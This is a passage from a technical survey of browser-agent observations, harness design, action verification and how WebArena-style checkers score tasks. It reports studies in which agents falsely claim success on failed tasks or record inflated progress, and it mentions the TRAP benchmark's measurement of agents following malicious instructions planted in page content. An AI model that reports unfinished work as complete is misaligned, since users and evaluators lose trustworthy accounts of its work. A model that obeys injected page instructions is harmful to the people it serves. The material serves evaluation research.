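Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on images are also more vulnerable to redesigns. With Set-of-Marks, Qwen-3 VL 8B scored 2.6% on the oldest design and 21.4% on the fourth, a range of 18.8 points. Its range was 7.4 points with HTML and 8.1 with the accessibility tree. A redesign usually changes a page's appearance more than its underlying code, which would explain the pattern.

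However, this evidence comes mainly from the Qwen models. Gemma's scores varied by 7.4 points with Set-of-Marks, hardly more than with HTML (7.2) or the tree (6.5), and by only 2.6 points with plain screenshots. The Qwen models' scores with plain screenshots were also stable, but they had little room to vary because the models failed nearly every task.

Text agents lost their advantage in stability when Ishmam and Marino trained them on a single design. They trained Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, on accessibility trees from the oldest version of the sites. It scored 23.0% on that version and progressively less on later ones. On the fifth, which imitates today's web, it scored 9.7%, compared with 18.8% before training. Training on five designs together solved most of the problem, with the model scoring 29.7% on the sixth, which it hadn't seen.

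HTML and the accessibility tree gave similar results in these tests, within about three points. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared the two on the easiest level of WorkArena, the benchmark of office tasks. More capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, did better with HTML than with the tree, while weaker open models often did worse. Within a model family, switching to HTML tended to hurt the smaller models' results more. Models also made better use of HTML when given more tokens for reasoning before acting.

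The HTML in that experiment included layout information that the tree lacked, so stronger models may have benefited from the extra content rather than from the format. Either way, shortening the page as much as possible suits weak models better than strong ones.

### Grouping the accessibility tree into regions

Region4Web reorganises the tree, but the agent still acts through element IDs. Kwon and Lee tested it on WebArena's 812 tasks with a limit of 30 steps. The complete system shows task-relevant regions in full and summarises the others. With it, success rates rose from 45.2% to 47.5% for GPT-5.1, from 39.4% to 41.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 40.4% to 43.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 38.2% to 39.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

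These gains average 2.3 points, and any one of them could be due to chance. The improvement across all four models is somewhat better evidence, although it would still happen one time in 16 if each model were independently as likely to get worse as to improve. Results for individual websites were mixed. GPT-5.1 improved on the map, the shop and GitLab but fell from 65.1% to 60.5% on the forum. When Kwon and Lee added the system to two existing agents based on GPT-4o, one gained 0.7 points and the other lost 0.8.

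The saving in tokens is much clearer. The median number of observation tokens per task fell by 25%, from 26,707 to 19,944, even counting the extra calls for choosing regions and the occasional request for the whole page. The agents therefore did at least about as well with fewer observation tokens.

Kwon and Lee also separated the effect of grouping from the effect of length, using GPT-5.1 on WebArena-Lite:

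- With the ordinary tree, the agent succeeded on 48.5% of tasks, with 5,410 tokens per observation.
- With the whole tree grouped into labelled regions, it succeeded on 50.3%, with 5,922 tokens.
- With a shorter tree made by selecting individual elements, it succeeded on 46.1%, with 4,013 tokens.
- With the full system, which selects whole regions, it succeeded on 53.9%, with 3,814 tokens.

The two short versions are nearly the same length, but their success rates differ by 7.8 points, or 13 tasks. This suggests that a shortened page is more useful when related elements, such as a product's name, price and button, stay together. But grouping elements without shortening the page led to only three more successes in 165 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

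### Adding a screenshot to the tree

Some tasks require an image. VisualWebArena, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents can use visual information in 910 tasks on three self-hosted sites. According to a summary by Kerboua and colleagues, it found that many web tasks depend on the content of a page's images, and that agents given only text miss things that are obvious to a person.

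It's less clear how much screenshots help with tasks that don't depend on pictures. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a small test of this. The benchmark, TRAP, measures how often agents follow malicious instructions planted in emails, reviews and other page content. Before choosing the accessibility tree for their main experiments, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tasks on a copy of Google Calendar, with and without screenshots.

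The agent completed its assigned task in 13 of 104 runs (12.5%) with the tree alone and in 9 of 105 (8.6%) with the tree and a screenshot. It followed the planted instructions in 9 runs with the tree alone and 11 with both. Korgul and colleagues found neither difference statistically significant and kept the tree alone, which was cheaper and worked with more models.

A sample of this size can rule out only large effects. The difference in completed tasks is −3.9 points, and its standard error is

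$$\sqrt{\frac{0.125 \times 0.875}{104} + \frac{0.086 \times 0.914}{105}} \approx 0.042$$

This gives a 95% interval from about −12 to +4 points. The results are consistent with screenshots having cut the number of completed tasks by more than half or having raised it by a third. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of four points, Korgul and colleagues would have needed roughly 950 runs in each condition.

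Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats every run as independent. The calendar site has only three ordinary tasks, which the benchmark pairs with 35 different planted instructions, so many of the runs were nearly the same. The test reasonably supports leaving out screenshots in a study of attacks, but it isn't evidence that they make no difference to browser agents in general.

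### The case for screenshots and the case for text

The main argument for using only screenshots is that they are available everywhere. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, with tasks that take people an average of 67.5 steps. Its software can supply accessibility trees, but all the reported experiments use only screenshots, because some applications have incomplete trees or none. If agents had trees on some platforms but not others, a difference in results between platforms might only reflect how well developers had labelled their applications.

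The strongest models of late 2026 completed most of the 48 web tasks from screenshots alone: GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 87.5%, Gemini 4 Argon on 81.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 70.8%. The human participants, who hadn't seen the tasks before, succeeded on 76.9%. These results suggest that a capable browser agent doesn't need the page's code.

Other models did much worse in the same conditions. Kimi K3 succeeded on 25.0% of the web tasks and Qwen 3.8 Max on 6.3%. Shen and colleagues also list errors typical of agents that rely on screenshots, such as clicking the button next to the right one, choosing the wrong spreadsheet cell and misreading text. They didn't run the same tasks with an accessibility tree, so we can't tell from the scores how many of these errors it would have prevented. All the web tasks use applications that the researchers built, which may be tidier than ordinary websites.

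Part of the argument for text is that it is exact. A tree contains an email address or order number as characters, which the model can copy without reading them from an image. In TRAP, Korgul and colleagues wanted every agent to receive the planted instructions exactly as written, and the tree guaranteed this. Clutter had only a small effect on the tree mode in *ComponentBench*, which also supports the argument, since an element keeps its name and ID however crowded the page is.

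Text is not always more efficient than a screenshot, despite its reputation. Korgul and colleagues ruled out full HTML because it used far more tokens than either a tree or a screenshot. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that adding a tree to a screenshot sharply increased the time per task in an experiment with desktop programs. The computer had to generate the tree, including elements hidden from view, and the model then had to process potentially thousands of extra tokens at every step. The effect varied between programs, and the experiment used only one task for each, so it can't establish a typical slowdown.

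An agent can offset some of the resources an observation uses by making fewer mistakes. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini took 71.8 seconds per successful task from pixels, 21.5 times as long as a person. It solved 19.0% of tasks in as few steps as the human reference when working from pixels, compared with 66.6% in the tree mode.

### One model in two harnesses

Scores from different harnesses are much harder to interpret. In WebArena-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 30.3% of the 300 tasks in one harness and 48.0% in another.

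The lower score comes from GenericAgent, a standard agent built on BrowserGym. At each step, it provides an accessibility tree and a Set-of-Marks screenshot and asks the model for its reasoning and an action. The higher score comes from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that Kerboua and colleagues connected to a browser through a set of tools.

The two harnesses also differed in access to audio and video, but this can't explain OpenCode's lead. GenericAgent scored lower even though its model could listen to recordings and watch videos directly, while the model in OpenCode had to request transcripts and still frames. When Kerboua and colleagues ran GenericAgent with transcripts and frames instead, it succeeded on 29.3% of tasks, almost the same as before. On the 221 tasks that involve no audio or video, the gap is even wider, with GenericAgent succeeding on 26.2% and OpenCode on 47.5%.

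Several other differences could explain the result. OpenCode's model could request a snapshot of the page, a search for particular text or a screenshot, and these requests didn't count towards the limit of 50 steps. Over the 300 tasks, it requested 423 snapshots, 357 searches and only 8 screenshots. It also ran 1,126 terminal commands and could read and write files, which let it store and process what it found.

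The step limit seems to have affected the two harnesses differently. Across eight models, 52.2% of GenericAgent's failed runs used all 50 steps, compared with 32.1% of OpenCode's failed runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Measuring how much the observation contributed to the 18-point gap would require keeping OpenCode's tools, prompts and step counting and changing only the information about the page. Kerboua and colleagues didn't run that experiment, so the gap doesn't show that trees with marked screenshots are poor observations. The researchers call for more controlled comparisons across harnesses.

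### Agents that write their own queries

Some recent agents have no fixed observation to compare. *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues), a project from Microsoft Research and the University of Hong Kong, gives the model a terminal and lets it control browsers by writing programs. The harness runs each command the model sends and returns the output, which may be printed text, a screenshot, a log or an error message.

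To find late invoices, for example, the agent might write a few lines like these, which use Playwright's functions for searching a page:

```python
rows = page.get_by_role("row").filter(has_text="Late")
print(rows.count())
for row in rows.all():
    print(row.inner_text())
```

The model then receives only the number of matching rows and their text, even if the page has thousands of elements. If the result looks wrong, it can print more of the page or save and inspect a screenshot. The program can also fill in a whole form or go through ten pages of results in one step. But the agent has to know what to look for. If the program searches for "Late" and the site uses "Overdue", it prints 0, and a careless agent may conclude that every customer has paid.

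With a limit of 100 steps, GPT-5.4 in Webwright succeeded on 86.7% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 84.7%. Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 as a conventional agent that received screenshots and clicked by coordinates, and Webwright did substantially better on easy, medium and hard tasks. On Odysseys, a benchmark of 200 long tasks that span several websites, GPT-5.4 scored 60.1% in Webwright and 33.5% as a base model. *CUAWright* (2026), which takes a similar approach, also reports that GPT-5.4 did better on Online-Mind2Web by writing code than by predicting coordinates, with the largest gains on hard tasks.

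These experiments keep the model and the tasks the same but change almost everything else. One step in Webwright can contain dozens of actions, so a 100-step limit lets it do much more than an agent that clicks once per step. Webwright also has a check against stopping too early. Before it can finish, the agent must run its final program in a fresh folder, save logs and screenshots, and judge from them whether it completed the task. If it decides it didn't, it must try again. A screenshot agent with the same check might improve too.

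OpenAI's own result for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, 92.8% with screenshots alone, also conflicts with Lu and colleagues' result. Their screenshot agent, built around the same model, scored below Webwright's 86.7%, so the two screenshot results differ by more than six points. The harness, the judge or changes to the live websites could explain the difference. In *ComponentBench*, where the harness and the checker stayed the same, replacing the tree with plain pixels changed GPT-5.4's score by 2.3 points.

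## Whether an agent can tell that its action worked

An agent uses its observations to choose an action and then to find out what the action did. The second is often harder. After a click, the harness sends a new view of the page, but the result may be in the database or another tab, or the request may still be on its way to the server.

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, puts the problem formally. Let $Y$ be 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 if it hasn't, let $S$ be the information the screen displays, and let $O$ be a screenshot. If completion depends on something outside $S$, then

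$$I(Y; O \mid S) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Once we know what is on the screen, a picture of it adds nothing. This is almost true by definition, and the screen is still a useful clue, since most confirmation messages follow a real save. But when success and failure look identical, even a perfect reader of screenshots can't distinguish them. The agent has to look elsewhere, for example by reopening the record.

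Abrich also trained a small model to detect failed desktop tasks from the first and last screenshots. It caught 52.1% of the failures in programs it hadn't seen during training and wrongly rejected 6.9% of the successful runs. He attributes the failures it missed to errors in files, mail folders and settings that didn't appear on screen, though a larger model might have caught some of them.

### A click with no effect

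If a click misses a button or lands on one that isn't working, the page still looks normal in a screenshot, the HTML and the accessibility tree, so the agent needs an earlier observation to compare it with. *LiveEvalBench* (2026) describes an agent that had to check whether an "Add Segment" button changed under the mouse pointer. The agent looked at the button only while hovering, saw nothing unusual, and wrongly reported that it didn't change.

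A harness can check whether an action changed the page. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a competition on live websites. Its model works from screenshots, but the harness also records a "fingerprint" of the DOM before and after each action: the page's address, title, number of nodes, length of text, scroll position and keyboard focus. If the two fingerprints match, the harness sends the model a message that nothing changed, naming the element it clicked. Comparing pixels would be less reliable, because a ticking clock or rotating banner changes the image even when the action has no effect.

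The fingerprint can be wrong too. Han's first version covered only the main page, so when a click inside an iframe worked, the harness reported "no detectable change" and the model abandoned the right approach. That version also missed a tooltip that replaced another of the same length. Changes drawn on a canvas don't alter the DOM, but a screenshot shows them.

Screenshots don't show the list of options in some dropdown menus, even though the options are in the DOM, because the browser draws the list outside the page. In one of Han's runs, the agent clicked the same dropdown nine times before giving up.

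*RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) describes a harness that refuses a second click on the same element if the first click left the DOM unchanged. It makes an exception for controls that switch on and off, because removing a filter can look like no change. Such exceptions matter because in Kwon and Lee's recordings, more than half of the actions that stayed on the same page neither added nor removed any elements.

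### A page that is still loading

Many websites first send a page that looks finished and then load the scripts that make it work. Playwright's documentation warns that a button may be visible and enabled before the page has attached its listener, the code that responds to a click, so a fast agent's click may do nothing. If the agent types into a field at this stage, the remaining scripts may erase the text.

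A screenshot or accessibility tree doesn't show whether a button has a listener. Another observation a few seconds later would show that the text has disappeared or that the click did nothing. Playwright recommends that developers disable controls until the page is ready. The tree would then mark the button as disabled, and a screenshot would usually show it greyed out.

Han's harness waits one to eight seconds for a page to settle after the agent opens it. This often prevents the agent from reading the page too early, but a page can look settled while its scripts are still loading.

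### A form that looks complete

In an example from *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), an agent had to rename a Chrome profile to "Thomas". In all three runs, the name appeared in the field. Two runs failed because the agent declared itself finished while the field was still in edit mode. In the third, the agent clicked outside the field before stopping, which saved the name.

A screenshot of the field would look almost the same in all three runs. An accessibility tree might show that the cursor was still in the field, but not whether the program had saved the name. *GUI-HARVEST* presents software that automatically revises an agent's harness. The software then added a rule that rejects the agent's first claim that it has finished after an unsaved edit. In three further runs, the agent then left the field and saved the name.

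Similarly, in the study by Gan and colleagues, an agent left a February sales report unfinished. It had only filled in the dates, but its written memory recorded substantial progress. The same model had completed this task in a run without the written guidance that the researchers were testing. Looking at the form would confirm only that the dates were right. The agent lacked evidence of the report itself, which either text or a screenshot would have shown.

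Software from Abrich's company uses up to three checks to confirm that a save worked. It first looks for a saved value or confirmation number on the current screen and checks that the form has left edit mode. It can then reopen the record, or read it from a separate browser session. It doesn't always reload the page, because that may submit some multi-page forms twice.

### A confirmation before the server accepts the change

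React, a widely used library for building web pages, has a feature called *useOptimistic* that lets a site display the expected result of an action before the server replies. When someone likes a post, for example, the heart can fill in at once. If the request then fails, the page returns to its previous state. During the wait, a screenshot, the HTML and the accessibility tree would all show the like. Some sites add a label such as "Adding..." until the server replies. Without one, an agent could detect the failure only by observing the page again later, which it won't do if it has already stopped.

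Waiting doesn't always help. In a task from *LiveUIBench* (2026), a user wanted to give a sensor medium priority, labelled "Normal" in the interface. The interface reported an update to normal priority, but independent checks found that the service had stored low priority. Checks after a refresh and after reopening the application also found low priority.

Many agents can't perform such a check on somebody else's website. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a booking page that shows a new travel date. The new date confirms that the page has changed, but not that the airline's system has processed a refund or cancellation.

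### Agents that repeat actions without effect

Agents also fail when the observation contains the evidence. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They set aside runs with a wrong or unclear verdict and diagnosed the earliest decisive error in the remaining 122. They attributed 39.3% of these errors to verification and feedback, 35.2% to planning, and 13.9% to execution and grounding, which includes clicking the wrong control. The rest were ambiguous or had other causes.

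In most of the feedback failures, the agent repeated an action that changed nothing. These cases made up 29.5% of all 122 failures. In one WorkArena task, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". In eight other cases the agent stopped too early, and in four it failed to check the result or checked it incorrectly.

These percentages depend on judgements about what the agent had noticed. Dong and colleagues classified repetition as a planning failure if the agent couldn't find an alternative, and as a feedback failure if it had a workable plan but didn't notice that an action had no effect. These two failures can look identical in a record. Dong and colleagues put 20 runs in the first category and 36 in the second, so at least 46% of the failures involved repetition, regardless of which category each run belongs in.

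Two language models made the initial diagnoses, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Human reviewers checked every run on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. Some of the evidence is also old, since the web runs came from a collection published in 2025, and 47 of the 122 failures were on OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks rather than only browser tasks.

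Studies of newer agents have found similar loops. Gan and colleagues classified 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs. In 32, the main cause of failure was that the agent scrolled up and down without learning anything new. In another 12, it repeated an identical action, a search or a route between pages. In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted 100 runs of a small screenshot-only agent by fixed rules, which leave less to an annotator's judgement. In 29 runs, the agent clicked the same point at least four times while the page stayed the same. In 42 others, it repeatedly went back or ended by scrolling. Only 11 of the 100 runs ended properly, although the agent's success rate on the full benchmark was 33.3%, so the sample may have been unusually poor or some of the loops may have occurred in successful runs.

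The harness causes some loops. In Han's first full test, the model's provider shrank each screenshot before the model received it, and the harness didn't correct for this. Every click therefore landed at three-quarters of its intended coordinates, and someone reading the records could easily have blamed the model. After Han fixed this and made some smaller changes, the agent went from 8 successes to 20 on a set of 24 tasks, and the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 67% to 4%.

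Accurate feedback didn't always stop an agent from repeating itself. Han added "no detectable change" messages to ten tasks on which the agent kept repeating itself, and the agent still failed all ten. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, acknowledged the messages in its reasoning and then repeated the action. Stopping a run after six steps without a change turned no failures into successes and ended one run that would otherwise have succeeded.

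Abrich's tests of GPT-6.2 Sol are more encouraging. The agent had to create several records, and a simulated crash erased its memory after it saved the first. When it received only form controls and links, it created a duplicate in 10 of 16 runs. When it also received the page's text and could keep notes, it created none in 32 runs. The saved record appeared in the text before the agent's next save in every run, so the agent had the information to avoid a duplicate. But Abrich changed six things between the tests and can't say which of them prevented the duplicates.

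### Agents' reports of their own progress

An agent's statement that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it succeeded. In the study by Gan and colleagues, the harness had the model judge after every action whether the intended change had occurred fully, partly or not at all. The model had screenshots from before and after the action, and it kept a written memory of verified facts, obstacles and estimated progress. This procedure seems to have helped a smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, which passed 31 of 165 tasks with it and 23 without it.

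In 18 of the 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs, the agent's memory recorded the task as at least 80% complete, and in seven of those it recorded 100%. Recorded completion tended to rise quickly at first, by an average of 23.6 percentage points after the first action and 19.0 after the second, but only 4.2 after the sixth.

Reviewers also measured progress independently by dividing each task into subgoals and checking them against the website's state and the screenshots. They could analyse 40 of the failed runs that had used up all their actions. At their best point, these runs had completed 56.2% of the subgoals on average. Eight reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%. The runs behind the seven claims of full completion may have ended before the action limit, so these figures don't directly check those claims.

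An agent can also be right when it reports full progress. In one run, GPT-5.5 found the right driving time between two places and reported 100% progress by its fourth step, but then wrote its final action in an invalid format.

False claims of success are far more common under a broader definition. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tests a system that divides computer tasks among several agents. In 111 of its 125 failed tasks, the system submitted an answer and reported success although the final state was wrong. In the other 14, it reported failure or ran out of its budget. This count includes any unsuccessful run that ended with a substantive answer, whereas Gan and colleagues counted explicit percentages in the agent's memory, so the two rates don't show that one system reports its results more accurately than the other.

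### Agents under network faults

On the real web, an action can fail because of the connection or the server. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) tested how agents respond to such failures by placing a proxy, a program that relays and can alter network traffic, between the agent and the website. The proxy simulated a network error by waiting ten seconds and then returning an error page, and a server error by returning the standard code 500. The researchers expected the agent to refresh the page in both cases, as a person would.

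They used GPT-4o with a different agent on each of three benchmarks: WebArena without its map tasks, WebVoyager, and REAL, which has copies of popular sites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, including in further tests where the prompt told the agent to refresh after a temporary error:

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with advice | Server error | Server error, with advice |
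|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

The agents received an error page, so the problem was mainly how they responded to it. On WebArena, network errors cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because the agent tended to declare the task impossible. On WebVoyager, they lengthened the average run from 17.1 steps to 24.4. The advice to refresh almost eliminated the loss on WebVoyager, but it made no meaningful difference to network errors on REAL, where the fall from 4.5% to 3.6% is a single task.

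GPT-4o dates from 2024, and its 12.4% on WebArena without faults is far below 2026 scores. Current agents' scores may therefore not fall by the same amount.

Kara and colleagues also delayed the scripts that make pages work, which left some buttons and images broken or missing. This fault produces no error message, so the agent has to notice it unprompted. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times and Qwen2.5-VL 37 times. GPT-OSS, which worked from text alone, reloaded them only 15 times. It was also much smaller than Qwen2.5-VL, so the lack of screenshots may be only part of the reason.

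## How WebArena-style checkers decide

When a run ends, WebArena's checker decides whether the agent completed the task, regardless of whether the agent says it did. The checker compares up to three things with values that people wrote beforehand: the agent's answer (`string_match`), the address of the page it stopped on (`url_match`), and content fetched from the website (`program_html`). Each task's configuration file specifies which of these to use. Other benchmarks have adopted the same functions. *WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao et al., 2025) uses them to check 532 tasks that are more tedious than WebArena's, on four of the same sites.

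### Checking an answer

`string_match` has three main versions. The strictest, `exact_match`, passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference. This works well when a question has one short answer in a standard form. One task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations, and the reference is "Samantha Jones". An agent that replies "The customer is Samantha Jones" fails even though it found the right person. Miyai and colleagues reduce this risk by stating the required format in the instruction, for example by telling the agent to give only the answer.

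The second version, `must_include`, passes any answer that contains the reference. Another task gives a phone number and asks for the customer's name and email address. The checker looks only for "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", so an answer can use any wording and can also include false information. If the agent listed the names and email addresses of every customer in the shop, the answer would pass, although the user still wouldn't know whose phone number it was.

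The third, `fuzzy_match`, uses a language model to judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. Zhou and colleagues use it where correct answers can take many forms, such as a task to compare walking and driving times between two places. The references are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". An answer might give the walking time as "2 hours 58 minutes" or "2:58", and it must pair each time with the right mode of travel. An answer that swapped the two times would still pass a `must_include` check for them.

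In the prompt, the model's task is to help a teacher grade a student. The prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and the model replies "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct". Only "correct" earns the point. The model doesn't receive the web page, so it will grade against the reference even if the reference is wrong. To reduce errors in the references, two people annotated each question, and a third decided when they disagreed.

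To test GPT-4 as the grader, Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 87% to almost 100%. They also generated 900 dates and 900 durations in various formats, and GPT-4 judged all of them correctly. Dates and durations account for 49 of the 82 tasks that use `fuzzy_match`. However, the wrong answers in the test were random, and a random date is easier to reject than one that is a day off. The results also apply only to GPT-4, and later users of the function have replaced it, as Miyai and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

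(Some tasks have no possible solution, and for those the expected answer is "N/A".)

### Checking an address

`url_match` compares the address of the agent's final page with a reference address. It suits tasks where the user wants to reach a particular page. One example is "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" (a merge request is a proposed change to a software project). The correct address ends in `merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`, and the part after the question mark limits GitLab's list to requests assigned to that user.

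The address is convenient evidence because GitLab records the filter in it, but many sites don't. If a script filters a list without changing the address, the address doesn't show whether the agent applied the filter. An exact comparison would also fail a correct run if an added sorting option changed the address, even though the page still listed the right merge requests. Nor does the address show whether the page loaded properly.

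### Checking a change to the website

Tasks that create or change something need evidence from the website. `program_html` gets it with a locator, a short piece of code that fetches the relevant content. Zhou and colleagues use three kinds, depending on what each site makes practical:

- A database query reads the stored data directly.
- An API call asks the site for the data through an interface meant for other programs.
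- A JavaScript selector picks out an element on a web page and reads its text.

The checker then applies `exact_match` or `must_include` to whatever the locator returns.

Even with a correct reference, a checker can misjudge a task if its locator points to the wrong page. Two WebArena tasks ask the agent to upvote the newest post in the deep learning forum. According to Minghao Chen's notes on a corrected copy of the benchmark, available on the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the original checker looked for the vote on the "hottest" post instead. For another task, creating a forum with a particular description and sidebar, Chen had to point the checker to the forum's edit page rather than its front page.

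### All the conditions must hold

When a task uses more than one function, the checker multiplies their scores. The documentation page OpenJarvis' *webchorearena_scorer*, from a project that reuses this code, gives the rule as a product of the answer, address and page scores:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} \times r_{\text{address}} \times r_{\text{page}}$$

The checker counts only the functions a task uses. Each scores 0 or 1, and a single 0 makes the whole result 0. When one function checks for several required strings, all of them must be present, so an agent that finds Sean Miller's name but not his email address gets no credit. The documentation describes an exception, in which a reference can list alternatives joined by "OR" and matching any one of them is enough.

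Under this rule, a checker's accuracy depends on how many conditions a task has and how reliable each one is. If a task has four conditions, and each wrongly rejects 3% of correct runs independently of the others, the checker will accept only $0.97^4$, or about 89%, of correct runs. But extra conditions also catch more incomplete runs, so a benchmark team might add them anyway.

### The New York post from start to finish

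The task from the introduction, "Post to ask 'whether I need a car in NYC'", shows how these parts fit together. In simplified code, the checker does this after the run:

```python
post_url = latest_post_url(final_state)
open_page(post_url)
post_text = run_js("document.querySelector('.submission__inner').outerText")

right_forum = "/f/nyc" in post_url
right_words = "a car in NYC" in post_text
passed = right_forum and right_words
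```

The third line is the JavaScript selector, which returns the text of the element with the class name `submission__inner`, where the post is held. The next two lines are `must_include` checks, one on the address and one on the text.

The checker depends on four words from the user's instruction. An agent that copies the instruction closely will include them. But consider two posts, both constructed for this explanation and both submitted to the New York forum:

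> **Constructed post 1:** Finally sold! Thanks to everyone who gave me advice on selling a car in NYC.

> **Constructed post 2:** I'm moving to New York next month. Do I need a car there, or will the subway be enough?

The first post passes because its address contains `/f/nyc` and its text contains "a car in NYC", although it includes no question. The second post is the question the user wanted answered, but it fails because the required words never appear together. Human reviewers in the study by Gan and colleagues also found successful changes that the checker's final rule had missed.

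Requiring a longer phrase wouldn't solve this. A check for "I need a car in NYC" would reject the first post, but also "Is it worth having a car in NYC?", which the original check accepts. A shorter phrase such as "car" would accept both constructed posts, along with unrelated posts that mention a car. A language model could compare the post's meaning with the instruction, as `fuzzy_match` does for answers, but Zhou and colleagues used only the two string comparisons for content on websites.

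The checker also examines only the latest post. If the agent posts the question and then publishes a second post thanking people in advance, the checker will examine the thank-you post instead of the question.

### The page, the database and the network

The evidence for a change can come from the rendered page, the stored record or the requests that the browser sent to the server. Each supports different conclusions:

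| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered page | What a user would find there, including the order of a list and any filter in use | Fields the page doesn't display, and whether a value on an open form has been saved |
| Database or API record | The values the website has stored, including hidden ones | Which page is open, how a list is sorted on screen, and anything the agent only read |
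| Network requests | What the browser asked the server to do, and in what order | Changes made only within the browser, and whether the server stored what it received |

In the introduction's example, an agent types a new price of $25 over the old $20 but never presses Save. A checker can catch this mistake by querying the database, by finding no save request in the network traffic, or by loading the page afresh, since the shop builds the page from its database. WebArena's page checks often use a freshly loaded page. In the New York task, for example, the checker opens the post's page after the run instead of relying on what the agent's browser displayed.

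Suppose the agent presses Save but the shop rejects the price. The browser has sent the right request, so a checker that looks only at the request will pass the run. The server's response may help, but some sites report a rejected form on an ordinary page with a normal status code. The database is the best evidence because it still lists the price as $20.

For other tasks, the database doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. If a user asks to see products sorted by price, sorting them changes the page but not the stored data. The browser may send the server a request for the sorted list, but some pages sort the products they have already loaded without contacting the server.

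*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal et al., 2026) recommends checking a website's or application's internal state whenever possible, because the result is deterministic and harder to manipulate than a judgement based on screenshots. Researchers can inspect internal state only on their own copies of websites, but they can also record network requests on live sites, since those requests pass through the agent's browser.

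Network records also remain available after the run. A checker that relies on a database must read its final state before the next reset erases it. With saved requests and responses, researchers can correct a checker and apply it to old runs without restarting the websites. *WebArena Verified*, ServiceNow's documentation for the repaired edition of WebArena, describes this kind of offline scoring. Under the rules in ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task has a check on the agent's final response. Tasks that involve reaching a page or changing something usually also have checks on network events, while tasks that only retrieve information may not need any.

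Whichever of these sources a checker reads, it still has to interpret the content. In the New York task, the page, the database and the submitted request would all contain the same sentence, and the checker would need a way to decide whether that sentence counts as asking the question.

### WorkArena's checks on office records

WorkArena largely avoids that problem by telling the agent exactly what to enter. Its 33 tasks run on ServiceNow's platform, where employees report faults, order equipment and look up company information. In a typical form task, the instruction gives the value of every field the agent has to fill in, which can be up to 26 fields. The checker then looks up the records the agent created and compares their values with the expected ones.

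The evidence depends on the kind of task, as *WorkArena* explains:

| Task | What the checker examines |
|---|---|
| Create a record with a form | The values in the new database record |
| Order from a catalogue | The items, amounts and options in the stored order |
| Filter or sort a list | The list on the open page |
| Open an application from the menu | The page the agent has reached |
| Log in as another user | The identity of the user now logged in |
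| Answer a question from a company article | The answer, against a set of acceptable versions |
| Read a chart | The numbers and labels in the answer |

For a question about customer satisfaction whose answer is "8.5/10", the checker also accepts "85%" and "8.5 out of 10". Listing the accepted answers makes the result predictable, since no language model has to interpret the response, but a person or program has to write the variants in advance.

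Comparing each field also makes some errors easier to catch. If the agent orders three laptops instead of two, the stored order has the wrong quantity, but a `must_include` check for the product names on the confirmation page would miss the error. Comparing fields works less well when the user leaves something open, as with a forum post, because no database field records whether the post asks if a newcomer needs a car.

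WorkArena also differs in when it checks, because its harness, BrowserGym, runs a task's `validate` function after every action, as Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues describe. The function returns a reward and indicates whether the task is over, so a run can end as soon as the agent has created the right record. The agent therefore doesn't always have to recognise that it has finished, which the previous section showed to be difficult. But this also makes the score weaker evidence of whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

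Each task also comes with a hand-written program that solves it. This shows that the task is possible and gives the developers at least one correct run on which to test the checker. If an update to ServiceNow moves a button or renames a field, the program will probably fail, which alerts the developers to the change. But the program can't show whether the checker would reject a different correct solution.

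### Why outcomes replaced recorded actions

The earlier benchmarks that compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence were easy to run because they didn't need a working website. The agent could choose each action based on a saved copy of the page that a person had seen while recording the sequence.

But they penalised other correct routes, and even a form can be filled in many ways. If a form has $k$ fields and the order doesn't matter, there are $k!$ equally good sequences, and a recording contains only one of them. A form with five fields has 120 such sequences, and one with 26 has about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

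Saved pages also limit what an agent can try. If the agent takes a route the person didn't take, the benchmark has no page to show. The agent can't open the wrong menu, notice the mistake and go back, as people often do.

Checking the result instead avoids both problems, but Zhou and colleagues had to build working websites, write a checker for each task and provide a way to reset everything afterwards. Benchmarks based on recordings are still in use. BrowserGym, for example, includes WebLINX, a static dataset of more than 31,000 examples taken from human browsing, each limited to one step.

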